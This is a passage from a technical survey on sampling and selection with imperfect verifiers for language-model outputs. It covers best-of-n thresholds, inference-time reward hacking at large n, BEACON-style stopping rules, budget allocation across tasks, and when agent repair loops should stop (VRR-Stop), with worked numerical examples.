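The simpler model, which used one TPR for all issues, lost almost as much as the fixed threshold, partly because it wrongly chose the strictest threshold at n = 16. The verifier was more lenient on easy issues, so one strict threshold rejected a larger share of the correct patches on hard issues, where few attempts succeed anyway. Modelling this difference gained 2.29 points over a fixed threshold (95% interval 1.52 to 3.12).

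Submitting the highest-scoring patch beat the best of the three thresholds by 1.8 points at n = 1 and by 4.4 points at n = 16. This is consistent with the result of Dorner et al., because Iyengar gave both methods the same maximum number of attempts and counted abstentions as failures. The comparison also gives thresholds no credit for withholding wrong patches. Iyengar did not test top-score selection with a minimum score, which could combine the advantages of both methods.

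Success under top-score selection was harder to forecast. With a pilot of six attempts per issue, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a power law fitted to the pilot's success rates. An issue's average score correlated with its solve rate (0.59), so the verifier looked better across all issues together (AUC 0.79) than it was within each issue (0.75). Correcting for this reduced SPLIT's error from 4.5 points to 3.3.

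The shape of the upper tail mattered even more. At n = 16, SPLIT's forecast was 2.4 points too high with the observed tails and 7.4 points too low with assumed normal tails. This is another reason to distrust a turning point based on normal distributions. The data stop at 16 attempts, so they don't show whether the resolve rate would decline at larger n.

### The same score on two benchmarks

The best selection method also depends on the task for Weaver, the verifier ensemble described earlier. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time for n between 4 and 64. Selecting by the LLM judges' verdicts gave about 81%. On GPQA, selecting by Weaver score gave only about 43%, while a single judge call per answer gave 46% to 49%.

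Iyengar does not explain the reversal. In terms of the formula, Weaver must often have given its highest scores on GPQA to wrong answers. So although Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported that Weaver did well against majority voting on average over several benchmarks, it may still select poorly on a particular one.

A pilot can compare the two methods on the same tasks, but detecting a small difference takes many tasks. Suppose that exactly one method is right on 20% of tasks, and that one method is 5 points more accurate overall. With 100 pilot tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the worse method could come out ahead. With about 320 tasks, the difference would be twice its standard error.

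### Tuning n or the strength of selection

If accuracy peaks at some sample count, a team can look for that peak with labelled answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers that each have a reward-model score and a true reward. The true reward can come from labels or from a judge too expensive for regular use.

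HedgeTune first converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The highest percentile among n samples has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected true reward is

∫₀¹ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. For right-or-wrong answers, r(u) is the precision at that percentile, and this is the top-score formula in another form. HedgeTune then finds the n at which the derivative is zero:

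∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

In the three-bin example, the solution is n = 12.4, which rounds to the best value of 12.

Khalaf and colleagues support this search with a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected value has at most one peak or trough as n varies. As stated, this seems too strong. If the highest-scoring 0.01% of answers in the example are all correct, while the rest of the top bin stays at 20%, accuracy is 73% at n = 12, 24% at n = 500 and 71% at n = 10,000. The curve then has both a peak and a trough, and the derivative is zero at each. The result does hold if precision rises and then falls only once along the score range. Calculating the expected reward for a range of n is safer than relying on a single solution.

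The method can also keep n fixed and weaken the selection. In soft best-of-n, the system picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and at very large λ the system almost always picks the highest-scoring one. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which the true reward and the percentile of the selected answer have zero covariance. At that λ, slightly stronger or weaker selection would barely change the expected true reward.

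In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score misleading only for the top few percent. With 5% of the answers affected, soft selection with a tuned λ gave an expected reward about 10% higher than ordinary top-score selection, starting at around n = 50. Following Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they also trained small reward models on preferences from a gold model and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ recovered the peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

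These experiments had far more true scores than a pilot with expert labels would. The calibration also depends on the top of the score range, where a small pilot has the least data. A result such as n = 12.4 should therefore be reported with the range of n that performs nearly as well. In the example, every n from 8 to 20 gives at least 70.7%, so a moderate error in n makes little difference.

### Plain or regularised selection

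Researchers disagree about whether top-score selection needs replacing. Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that it is not optimal in general, because of reward hacking at large n, and proposed a more complex alternative. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion using a different measure of success, the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer is better than a random one from the same generator, with ties counting as half.

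They measure the reward model's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers. Their upper bound on the shortfall from a better comparison model has two terms. One is proportional to n·ε·ln(1/ε) and accounts for reward hacking. The other shrinks as n grows and reflects how hard it is to find answers as good as the comparison model's. They also prove that no other way of selecting from the same samples can do much better in the worst case, so top-score selection with a well-tuned n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

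For right-or-wrong answers, the win rate is ½ + ½·(P − p), so the n that maximizes win rate also maximizes accuracy. Huang and colleagues had already found top-score selection optimal in this case. The disagreement mainly concerns open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, where answers have many levels of quality.

The bound is of little help in choosing n. If we ignore its unspecified constants, the first term exceeds 1 at n = 5 when ε is 10%. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for n of 5 or more. It also describes the worst case rather than the verifier in use, which a labelled pilot would measure directly.

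Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n can do harm. They propose drawing n samples and picking at random from the top n/M by score, rounded up. With M = 4, the system picks one of the three highest-scoring answers out of 12, or one of the 25 highest out of 100. Their bound for this method does not get worse as n grows. The method in effect sets its threshold at a fixed percentile rather than a fixed score, so it also adjusts when a new generator's scores are all higher.

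| n | Highest score | Random choice from the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73.2% | 66.6% |
| 100 | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 78.5% |
| no limit | 20.0% | 80.0% |

In the three-bin example, plain selection is better at its best n and reaches 73% with only 12 samples. The regularised version needs many more samples to match that, but it ends higher and is safe if n is larger than planned.

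The regularised version still requires a choice of M. With unlimited samples in the example, M = 2 gives 46.7%, M = 4 gives 80%, M = 20 gives 70% and M = 100 gives 20%. A poor M can do as much harm as a poor n, and choosing M requires the same labels from the top of the score range. Sriraman and Block expect plain top-score selection to remain the usual method where a decline at large n is not a concern. That seems reasonable for a team that pays for each sample and has enough labels to find a broad peak. Regularised selection is more attractive if n varies with the available computing power, or if another team may later raise n without remeasuring the verifier.

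## Stopping task by task under a shared budget

A system that draws one answer at a time can decide how many to draw as it goes. It stops at the first acceptance, and after each rejection it either tries again or gives up. Every rejection lowers the chance that the generator can solve the task, so the next attempt is worth less than the last. The system should give up when the next attempt isn't worth the compute it would use, or when an attempt on another task would be worth more.

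### Updating the belief about one task

Take the beta distribution fitted earlier to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, with α = 0.33 and β = 0.90, as the belief about a new task's solve rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, a rejected answer must be wrong, and the update adds 1 to β. After k rejections, the expected solve rate is

0.33/(1.23 + k)

It falls from 26.8% to 14.8% after one rejection and to 10.2% after two.

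*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the best stopping rule for pass/fail rewards by working backwards from the last permitted draw. Because the expected solve rate can only fall after a failure, the rule simplifies to drawing again if that rate is higher than the penalty for a draw, measured as a fraction of the benefit of a correct answer. With a penalty of 0.05, the system stops after six failures. The rule doesn't account for false positives, because it counts every pass as a true success.

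To include them, put the expected solve rate, m, into the earlier formula for an attempt's value. At cost ratio c, the next attempt is worth

TPR·m − c·FPR·(1 − m)

minus its price. With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 1 and free attempts, this is positive as long as

k < α/(c·FPR) − β

The table gives the value of the next attempt at a cost ratio of 1.

| Rejections so far | Expected solve rate | Value at FPR 5% | Value at FPR 10% |
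|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8% | +0.232 | +0.195 |
| 1 | 14.8% | +0.105 | +0.063 |
| 2 | 10.2% | +0.057 | +0.012 |
| 3 | 7.8% | +0.032 | −0.014 |
| 5 | 5.3% | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| 6 | 4.6% | −0.002 | −0.050 |

The system should give up after three rejections if the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%, and after six if it is 5%. Suppose the verifier accepted 5 of 50 wrong answers in a pilot. The exact 95% interval for the FPR runs from 3.3% to 21.8%, so the limit could be anywhere from 1 to 10 attempts.

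The limit is even more sensitive to whether the FPR varies between tasks. If it does, a rejection is also evidence that this task's tests are strict. Iyengar's simulated verifier for MATH has FPRs that vary in this way (parameters 0.2 and 1.8). The expected FPR on a task then falls from 10% to 0.2/(2 + k) after k rejections of wrong answers, or 4% after three. At a cost ratio of 1, another attempt is always worthwhile, whereas the limit was three attempts with a fixed FPR of 10%. At a cost ratio of 2, the limit rises from one attempt to five.

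If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, a rejection is weaker evidence that the solve rate is low. The update weights each possible solve rate p by the chance of a rejection, 1 − TPR·p − FPR·(1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, one rejection lowers the expected solve rate to 16.6%, compared with 14.8% if the verifier never rejected correct answers.

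If every task starts with the same belief and the verifier returns only pass or fail, updating the belief on a single task only produces another fixed n. The system learns nothing except the number of rejections, so "give up after three rejections" is the same as first-accepted selection with n = 3, which the two-difficulty calculation would find in advance. Deciding when to stop during sampling helps only if the system can move the saved attempts to other tasks, knows something about individual tasks beforehand, or has verifier scores that carry more information than pass or fail.

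### Moving saved attempts to unsolved tasks

Iyengar tested the first of these possibilities with an online version of SPLIT on CodeContests. The online version starts from the simulated tasks that SPLIT uses for planning, each with its own solve rates and verifier error rates. After each rejection on a real task, it gives more weight to the simulated tasks on which a rejection was likely. It then chooses the generator with the highest probability of a correct acceptance per unit of budget. If the tasks share one budget, it chooses the task in the same way.

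| Budget per task | Success of the fixed plan | Budget used when stopping at the first acceptance | Success with re-planning and a shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90% | 95% | 3.16% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 93% | 7.82% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 85% | 11.61% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 75% | 16.03% |

Stopping at the first accepted sample succeeded about as often as the fixed plan and saved 5–25% of the budget. The saving is small because the generators never solve most of these tasks and the public tests rarely accept a wrong program, so the system draws every sample it is allowed on those tasks.

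Moving the unused budget to unsolved tasks and re-planning raised success by 0.56 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.80. This was about as good as the best fixed plan in hindsight. Most of the gain came from sharing the budget. Re-planning added only 0.19 points over stopping early and keeping the original mix of generators, which could be due to chance.

Iyengar notes that the policy ignores the risk that a wrong acceptance will end a task. The policy uses the verifier's error rates in its update, but chooses the next attempt only by the chance of a correct acceptance. Suppose each sample from generator A has a 20% chance of a correct acceptance and a 20% chance of a wrong one, while each sample from generator B, at the same price, has chances of 18% and 1%. The policy chooses A, which succeeds on 50% of such tasks if sampling continues until an acceptance, while B would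 succeed on 95%. CodeContests hardly tests this weakness because wrong acceptances are rare there. The experiment also simulated samples from each task's measured rates instead of running a live system.

### Which tasks should get the attempts

Many allocation methods give harder tasks more attempts. *Give Up to Get More* argues that this is wrong for tasks the generator has almost no chance of solving. If the system must fix the number of attempts in advance, attempt k + 1 adds a solved task only if the first k fail and this one succeeds, which has probability

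p(1 − p)^k

After k independent attempts at a task with solve rate p, one more attempt raises the chance of having at least one correct answer by p(1 − p)^k. For a given k, this gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), because an easy task probably has a correct answer already and a very hard one probably won't get one from the next attempt. If the system keeps adding attempts to a task while each raises that chance by more than 0.05, it gives no attempts to a task with a solve rate of 4%, three at 6%, seven at 10%, four at 50% and two at 90%.

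The paper used samples from Brown and colleagues and other public sources to compare the best possible allocation with several published rules that give harder tasks more attempts. Every rule received the true solve rates. The best rule captured at least half of the available gain over equal allocation on workloads that the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard workloads. Good results on an easy benchmark therefore don't show that a rule will work well on a difficult one.

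If a verifier checks each answer as it arrives, the system knows which tasks are still open, and the factor (1 − p)^k drops out. The best task to try next is the open one with the highest expected solve rate. If the system starts with the same belief about every task, that is always a task with the fewest rejections, so the system takes the open tasks in turn. More elaborate policies that started without information about individual tasks never beat taking turns by more than 0.3 points.

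Past results on the same tasks can help decide which ones to keep trying. *Give Up to Get More* sorted tasks into five groups by a related model's pass rate and gave each group its own starting belief about how often its tasks would be solved. A policy called Thompson sampling then drew a random solve rate for each open task from the current belief and tried the task with the highest draw. The paper tested this on Pythia-1.4B, a weak model that solves 1.3% of MATH problems per attempt, using past results from Pythia-6.9B. With a budget of 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 14% to 27%.

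The gain over taking tasks in turn depends on how well the past results rank the tasks. In a controlled test that added noise to the records, the gain for Pythia-1.4B was 12.2 points at a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true solve rates, 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42. At 0.29, the policy did 0.8 points worse. Strong language models that judged difficulty from the problem text reached correlations of only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models, and their ratings added at most 1.7 points. The records are therefore useful for a benchmark or regression suite that a team runs repeatedly, but not for new user requests.

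Using past results can also lower accuracy on easy workloads. With fresh samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taking tasks in turn solved 91% of the problems at 16 attempts each. Thompson sampling with records from the 7B version lost 4.2 points because it gave too few attempts to the few hard problems that still needed them. Mixing the record-based belief with the general one removed the loss.

### When wrong acceptances erase the gain

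These results assume a perfect verifier. *Give Up to Get More* also reports results with added verifier errors that the policy did not account for. The table shows how many percentage points Thompson sampling with past results gained over taking tasks in turn, at 16 attempts per task. In the last row, attempts count against the budget by output length, and the verifier makes no errors.

| Condition | Pythia-1.4B on MATH | Pythia-6.9B on MATH | Gemma-2B on MATH | Llama-3-8B on CodeContests |
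|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +11.1 | +11.7 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| FPR of 1% | +10.1 | +8.8 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| FPR of 2% | +6.7 | +7.3 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| FPR of 5% | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| 20% of correct answers rejected | +12.1 | +11.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| Charged by length | +13.2 | +14.5 | +5.1 | +3.6 |

Rejecting a fifth of correct answers made little difference, while accepting 5% of wrong ones removed almost all of the gain. Each figure is an average of only 20 simulated runs, so differences of about a point may be noise.

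The paper's explanation is that false positives end sampling on the tasks the generator can't solve. A task with a per-sample acceptance probability s takes 1/s attempts on average before the verifier accepts an answer. For a task the generator never solves, s equals the FPR, so at an FPR of 5% the system submits a wrong answer after 20 attempts on average. In the Pythia-1.4B workload, 64% of the problems had no correct sample. Sampling those problems until the verifier accepts a wrong answer takes 0.64 × 20, or 12.8 attempts per problem in the whole workload. A budget of 16 attempts per problem then leaves about nine for each solvable problem, which is nearly enough to get an acceptance on all of them, so the order in which the system tries the tasks hardly matters.

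More generally, the gain disappears once the budget per task reaches the average of 1/s over all tasks. With a TPR of 1 and u attempts per task, the FPR at which this happens is the solution of

average of 1/(p + (1 − p)·FPR) = u

The next table gives that FPR for u = 16, together with the model's upper limit on any policy's gain in percentage points.

| Workload | Tasks never solved | FPR at which the gain is zero | Limit at FPR 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
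|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 64% | 5.5% | 17.1 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 55% | 5.3% | 17.5 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 34% | 3.8% | 15.6 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 91% | 5.9% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The model replaces random waiting times with their averages, so its limit on the gain is approximate. The simulated gain slightly exceeded this limit in a few cases. For example, on CodeContests at a false-positive rate of 2%, the simulated gain was 1.9 points and the limit was 1.6.

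For Pythia-1.4B, half of the limit remains when the budget per task times the FPR is about 0.25. At 16 attempts per task, that is an FPR of about 1.6%. To be 90% confident that the FPR is below that level, a team would need to test the verifier on 147 wrong answers and have it accept none of them. The pilot in the worked example, with 50 wrong answers, is too small to show this.

These figures count solved tasks and ignore wrong submissions, which do the most damage at an FPR of 5%. In a set of 100 tasks, suppose 64 are hopeless and 36 have a solve rate of 30%. The TPR is 1, the FPR is 5%, and the budget is 1,600 attempts. Getting an acceptance on every task takes about 1,390 attempts on average. The system then submits about 32 correct answers and 68 wrong ones, regardless of which tasks it tries first. At a cost ratio of 1, the payoff is about −36.

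If the system stops each task after four rejections, it submits 26 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, for a payoff of +11. It uses about 320 of the 1,600 attempts and should leave the rest unused. If the hopeless tasks were identified in advance and skipped, the system would submit 32 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, for a payoff of +28. Past results can therefore raise the payoff a great deal even when they no longer increase the number of solved tasks, provided that the system may abstain instead of using the whole budget.

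Such records need true labels, as in the paper's experiments. A team's old logs may contain only the verifier's verdicts. In those logs, a task the model cannot solve would appear to have a 30% pass rate if its weak tests accept 30% of wrong answers, and the policy would favour it.

*Give Up to Get More* also proves that verifier errors don't change the best order of tasks if the solve rates are known and the only aim is to solve as many as possible. If each accepted wrong answer carries a penalty c, the value of an attempt includes −c·FPR·(1 − p), so it may be better to try a task with strict tests before a slightly easier one with weak tests.

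Reward models used as verifiers did poorly on hard problems. One test used MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, with the best reward model tested set to accept 5% of wrong answers. With two attempts per task, taking tasks in turn solved 12.6% and submitted wrong answers on 7.2%. The correct answers outweigh the wrong ones only if a wrong answer counts less than 1.75 times as much as a correct one. Using past results added 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 with a perfect verifier. On hard GPQA questions, sampling with another reward model at the same setting solved 1.0% and submitted wrong answers on 7.8%.

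### Stopping on reward scores

Scores can give a system more information than verdicts about whether another sample is likely to be better. BEACON's main version treats a task's scores as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the mean and spread as it samples. It stops when the expected improvement in the best score is too small to justify another sample, then submits the highest-scoring answer.

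The classical version of this problem, with a known distribution, shows how the rule works. If the scores have standard deviation σ and the best so far is z standard deviations above the mean, one more sample raises the best score by an expected

σ·(φ(z) − z·(1 − Φ(z)))

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. At a price of 0.1 and σ = 1, the system stops once it has a score 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, which takes about 5 draws on average. At σ = 3, it waits for a score 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, which takes about 13.

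BEACON draws at least three samples before deciding, because it has to estimate the mean and spread of the scores. It then compares the standardised best score with a precomputed table that accounts for the remaining draws and the information they might add about the distribution. Wan and colleagues tested it on 120 competition mathematics problems with a limit of 32 samples. The accuracies below use a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model.

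| Generator | One sample | Best of 32 | BEACON | Samples used by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The savings are large and the loss of accuracy is small. For the Llama model, the loss is well within the variation between repeated runs. But the rule does not account for verifier errors. It maximises the reward-model score minus a penalty for sampling, and Wan and colleagues state that its optimality depends on accurate scores.

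Unreliable scores could even make the rule draw more samples, because it samples longer when scores vary widely. Yano and colleagues found that accuracy eventually falls with more samples if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct ones. The 32-sample cap limits this damage, since many of the estimated points where accuracy starts to fall lie beyond it.

The rule also has no option to abstain. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first three attempts fail and get similarly low scores, and BEACON stops because further samples seem unlikely to be better. That saves computation, but without a minimum score the system still submits a failed proof.

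### Raising the threshold as samples accumulate

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) combines early stopping with a minimum score. Its reward model learns from comparisons in which the labeller may reject every answer, so a score above zero means that an answer is probably acceptable. An ordinary reward model learns only which of two answers is better. The system draws small batches until the best score so far passes a threshold. If no answer passes by the end of the budget, it can abstain.

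The threshold rises with the total number of samples, N, because the best of many bad answers may get a high score by chance. Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts and compute the share F(x) of answers that score x or less. They then choose the threshold τ for which

F(τ)^N = F(0)

The best of N answers to a hard prompt then passes the threshold τ as often as a single answer passes zero. If 1% of single answers score above zero, only about one answer in 3,200 exceeds the threshold for N = 32. In their experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.60 at N = 16 and 0.75 at N = 32.

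In that experiment, a small model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled each continuation as acceptably positive or not. It compared, with a budget of 32, a single batch with a threshold of zero against two batches of 16 whose thresholds either rose or stayed at zero.

| Method | Acceptable answers accepted | Unacceptable answers accepted | Precision | Share of acceptable answers accepted |
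|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 32 | 1,539 | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches, rising threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |
| Two batches, threshold of zero | 1,510 | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also gave up 486 acceptable answers to avoid 147 unacceptable ones. If abstaining is worth zero, the exchange pays only at cost ratios above 486/147, or 3.3. The fixed threshold reduced the average running time by 22% and did nothing to limit false acceptances. (Each row adds up to 2,000 cases once rejections are included, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.)

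So the rising threshold only partly accounts for the verifier's errors. It keeps the error rate near that of a single sample, whatever that rate is, but does not lower it to a level the user has chosen. Checking after every batch also adds some risk. If the chance of passing zero with one answer to a hard prompt is small, the chance of passing at some point in L batches is about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L times as high, which is 1.5 times for two batches and 2.7 times for eight.

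A more serious weakness is that Rho and Lee use the reward model itself to decide which prompts are hard. They draw 150 answers per prompt and test whether fewer than 5% are acceptable by its scores. With their settings, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of the 150 scores above zero. The calibration set therefore excludes any prompt on which the reward model scores many bad answers above zero, even though such prompts cause the most false acceptances. Setting the thresholds on labelled wrong answers, with the procedure adapted earlier from Sadhuka and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

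## Repair loops in agents: when the estimate is too weak to act on

When the verifier rejects an answer, many agents ask a model to repair it, often with the verifier's feedback attached, instead of drawing a fresh one. They then check the result. Each candidate depends on the one before it, and a further round can break a correct answer. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It (2026)* documents this in loops where a language model patches code until it finds no more bugs. The model sometimes damages correct code by removing "pseudo-bugs".

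Whether repair beats resampling seems to depend on the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) allowed up to eight attempts and found that fresh samples beat repair for code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but found no significant difference at 7 billion. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared five attempts of each kind on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat resampling for the three stronger of four models, and used fewer tokens for all four.

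### Four rates and a stopping point

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, a July 2026 preprint by Wu, Shen and colleagues, presents VRR-Stop, a method for deciding when to stop repairing. It describes a loop with four rates. The verifier has a false-positive rate (FPR) and a false-rejection rate, which is one minus the true-positive rate (TPR). The repairer has a repair rate, α, which is the probability that a repair makes a wrong answer correct, and a damage rate, β, which is the probability that a repair makes a correct answer wrong.

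In each round, the verifier judges the current answer M times and accepts it S times. If b is the probability that the answer is correct, the verdicts update its odds, b/(1 − b):

new odds = old odds × (TPR/FPR)^S × ((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR))^(M−S)

One more repair then changes the probability of a correct answer by

gain = (1 − b)·α − b·β

The gain is zero at b = α/(α + β). The system repairs the answer when b is below that value and submits it otherwise.

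Wu and colleagues measured all four rates for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K in a "stress setting", where the repairer receives a corrupted copy of the problem. The TPR was 0.823, the FPR 0.364, α 0.320 and β 0.786, which puts the stopping point at 0.289. Initially, 70% of answers were correct. If the verifier accepts an answer in 4 of 8 verdicts, b falls from 0.70 to 0.27 and a repair gains 0.024. With one more acceptance, b is 0.75 and a repair loses 0.51.

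The same stopping point appears in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as the accuracy that repeated self-correction approaches. The theory assumes constant rates, and its predictions from one round closely matched accuracy over five. But in the stress setting, if the first-round rates had stayed constant, repairing every answer five times would have left about 29% correct, while Wu and colleagues measured 11.6%.

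### Rising acceptance, falling validity

If the verifier's error rates stay fixed, the share of answers it accepts is FPR + (TPR − FPR)·Q, where Q is the share that are correct. As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, acceptance can rise only if Q rises. But if repair makes wrong answers more likely to pass, acceptance can rise even if Q doesn't. This can happen, for example, when a repair removes whatever the verifier flagged but leaves the answer wrong.

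In this invented example, α is 0.2, β is 0.3 and the TPR stays at 0.8, while the FPR rises with each repair.

| Repairs | Correct answers | FPR | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Answers accepted if the FPR stayed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 65% | 86% | 65% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 71% | 62% | 58% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 75% | 77% | 49% | 54% |

Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would keep repairing.

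This happened to one GSM8K answer in the stress setting. The model correctly calculated a charge of $75, but only 4 of 8 verdicts accepted it. The repairer's copy of the problem had "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so it changed the answer to $40, which 6 of 8 verdicts accepted. A milder version of the problem occurs in repairs of infrastructure code, without planted errors. In *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), the pass rate peaked at the fourth iteration, while security regressions kept accumulating after the third.

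### Testing whether the estimate settles the decision

Whether to repair again depends only on whether the gain exceeds a threshold, so a large error in an estimated rate may do no harm. The threshold is zero, or higher if repairs cost money. Wu and colleagues put an interval around the estimated gain by combining the confidence limits of the estimated rates in the least favourable way. The estimate supports another repair if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and stopping if the whole interval lies at or below it. If the interval contains the true gain with 95% probability, the decision is right with at least that probability.

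Suppose a team labels 300 repairs in the stress setting. Of 90 wrong answers, 29 become correct, and of 210 correct answers, 165 become wrong. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.235 to 0.424 for α and 0.725 to 0.836 for β. After 5 acceptances out of 8, the gain lies between −0.57 and −0.44, so the system should stop. After 4 acceptances, it lies between −0.05 and +0.12, so 300 labels are too few to show whether repair helps or hurts. Uncertainty about the verifier's rates would widen both gain intervals.

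Two quantities determine how much data the test needs. One is the verifier's discrimination, J = 1 − FPR − false-rejection rate, which equals TPR − FPR. The other is Δ, the distance of the true gain from the threshold. For an idealised loop, Wu and colleagues give the required calibration sample as at least

N ≈ C·ln(1/δ)/(M·J²·Δ²)

where δ is the accepted risk of failure and C is an unspecified constant. The bound can't supply an actual sample size, but it does allow comparisons. Halving J or Δ quadruples the sample. By this formula, the case with 4 acceptances needs about 450 times as much data as the case with 5.

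In simulations with 300 calibration samples, the estimated gain had the wrong sign 18.3% of the time when J was at most 0.15 and Δ was at most 0.10, and 1.4% of the time when J was above 0.4 or Δ was above 0.30. These simulations are the main evidence for the test, because VRR-Stop didn't use it in the experiments below and instead acted on the sign of the estimated gain, however wide the interval.

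### Calibration with few labels

VRR-Stop estimates α and β from at most 300 labelled before-and-after pairs. It estimates the verifier's rates without labels, by counting how many times the verifier accepts each answer. If verdicts are independent, correct answers cluster around one acceptance rate and wrong answers around a lower one. The expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the two clusters that best fit the counts.

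The clusters may not separate correct answers from wrong ones, because a persuasive wrong answer receives mostly favorable verdicts, as a correct one does. On 300 GSM8K answers with 16 verdicts each, the method estimated the FPR at 0.23 when the true value was 0.49, though its TPR estimate of 0.91 was close to the true 0.88. It underestimated the FPR by 0.16 to 0.31 in all eight Qwen configurations and by 0.66 for a Mistral verifier.

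Errors of that size would be serious in resampling. At a solve rate of 50%, the estimated rates imply a precision of 80%, while the true rates give 64%. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the break-even precision is 67%, so a system relying on the estimate would sample without limit when it should abstain.

### Results in seven settings

The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct. "Five repairs" means repairing every answer five times, regardless of the verdicts. VRR-Guard is the fallback described below.

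| Setting | J | α | β | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen-3B, normal | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3B, stress | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B, stress | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B, stress | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
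| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| BFCL (tool use), single call | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

(For MATH-500, the preprint also prints a J of 0.22, but the verifier error rates it reports give 0.77.)

In the headline result, shown in the second row, VRR-Stop beat a fixed five repairs per answer by 60.6 points and averaged 0.72 repairs per answer. But never repairing would have gained 58.4 of those points, and the remaining 2.2 have a 95% interval of −0.4 to +4.8. A loop that stopped when a majority of verdicts accepted the answer reached 69.0%.

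VRR-Stop clearly beat no repair only in the normal setting, where five fixed repairs did better still. It would have been enough to measure α and β on labelled repairs, and to repair every answer if the initial accuracy was below α/(α + β). This much simpler rule picks the better of the two fixed policies in all seven settings. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same break-even condition and shows that it becomes demanding for accurate models. At an initial accuracy of 95%, repairs must fix wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which they break correct ones to break even.

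Damage rates are far higher in the stress settings than in ordinary self-correction. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open-weight models revised their answers without new evidence. In six representative cases, revision broke 1.4% to 19.1% of correct answers. Revision still lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations, so repair can do harm even without a corrupted prompt. The rates also depend on what the repairer is shown. When Reitich gave a model another model's output alongside its own passing program, the share of programs it broke rose from 7.8% to 28%.

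VRR-Stop also fails when conditions change. In one experiment, repairs at first completed answers that a length limit had cut short, and accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds. Wu and colleagues then began corrupting the repairer's prompt, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth round. VRR-Stop ended at 69.3% accuracy. It predicts one round ahead using rates from the first round, so its predictions couldn't account for the change.

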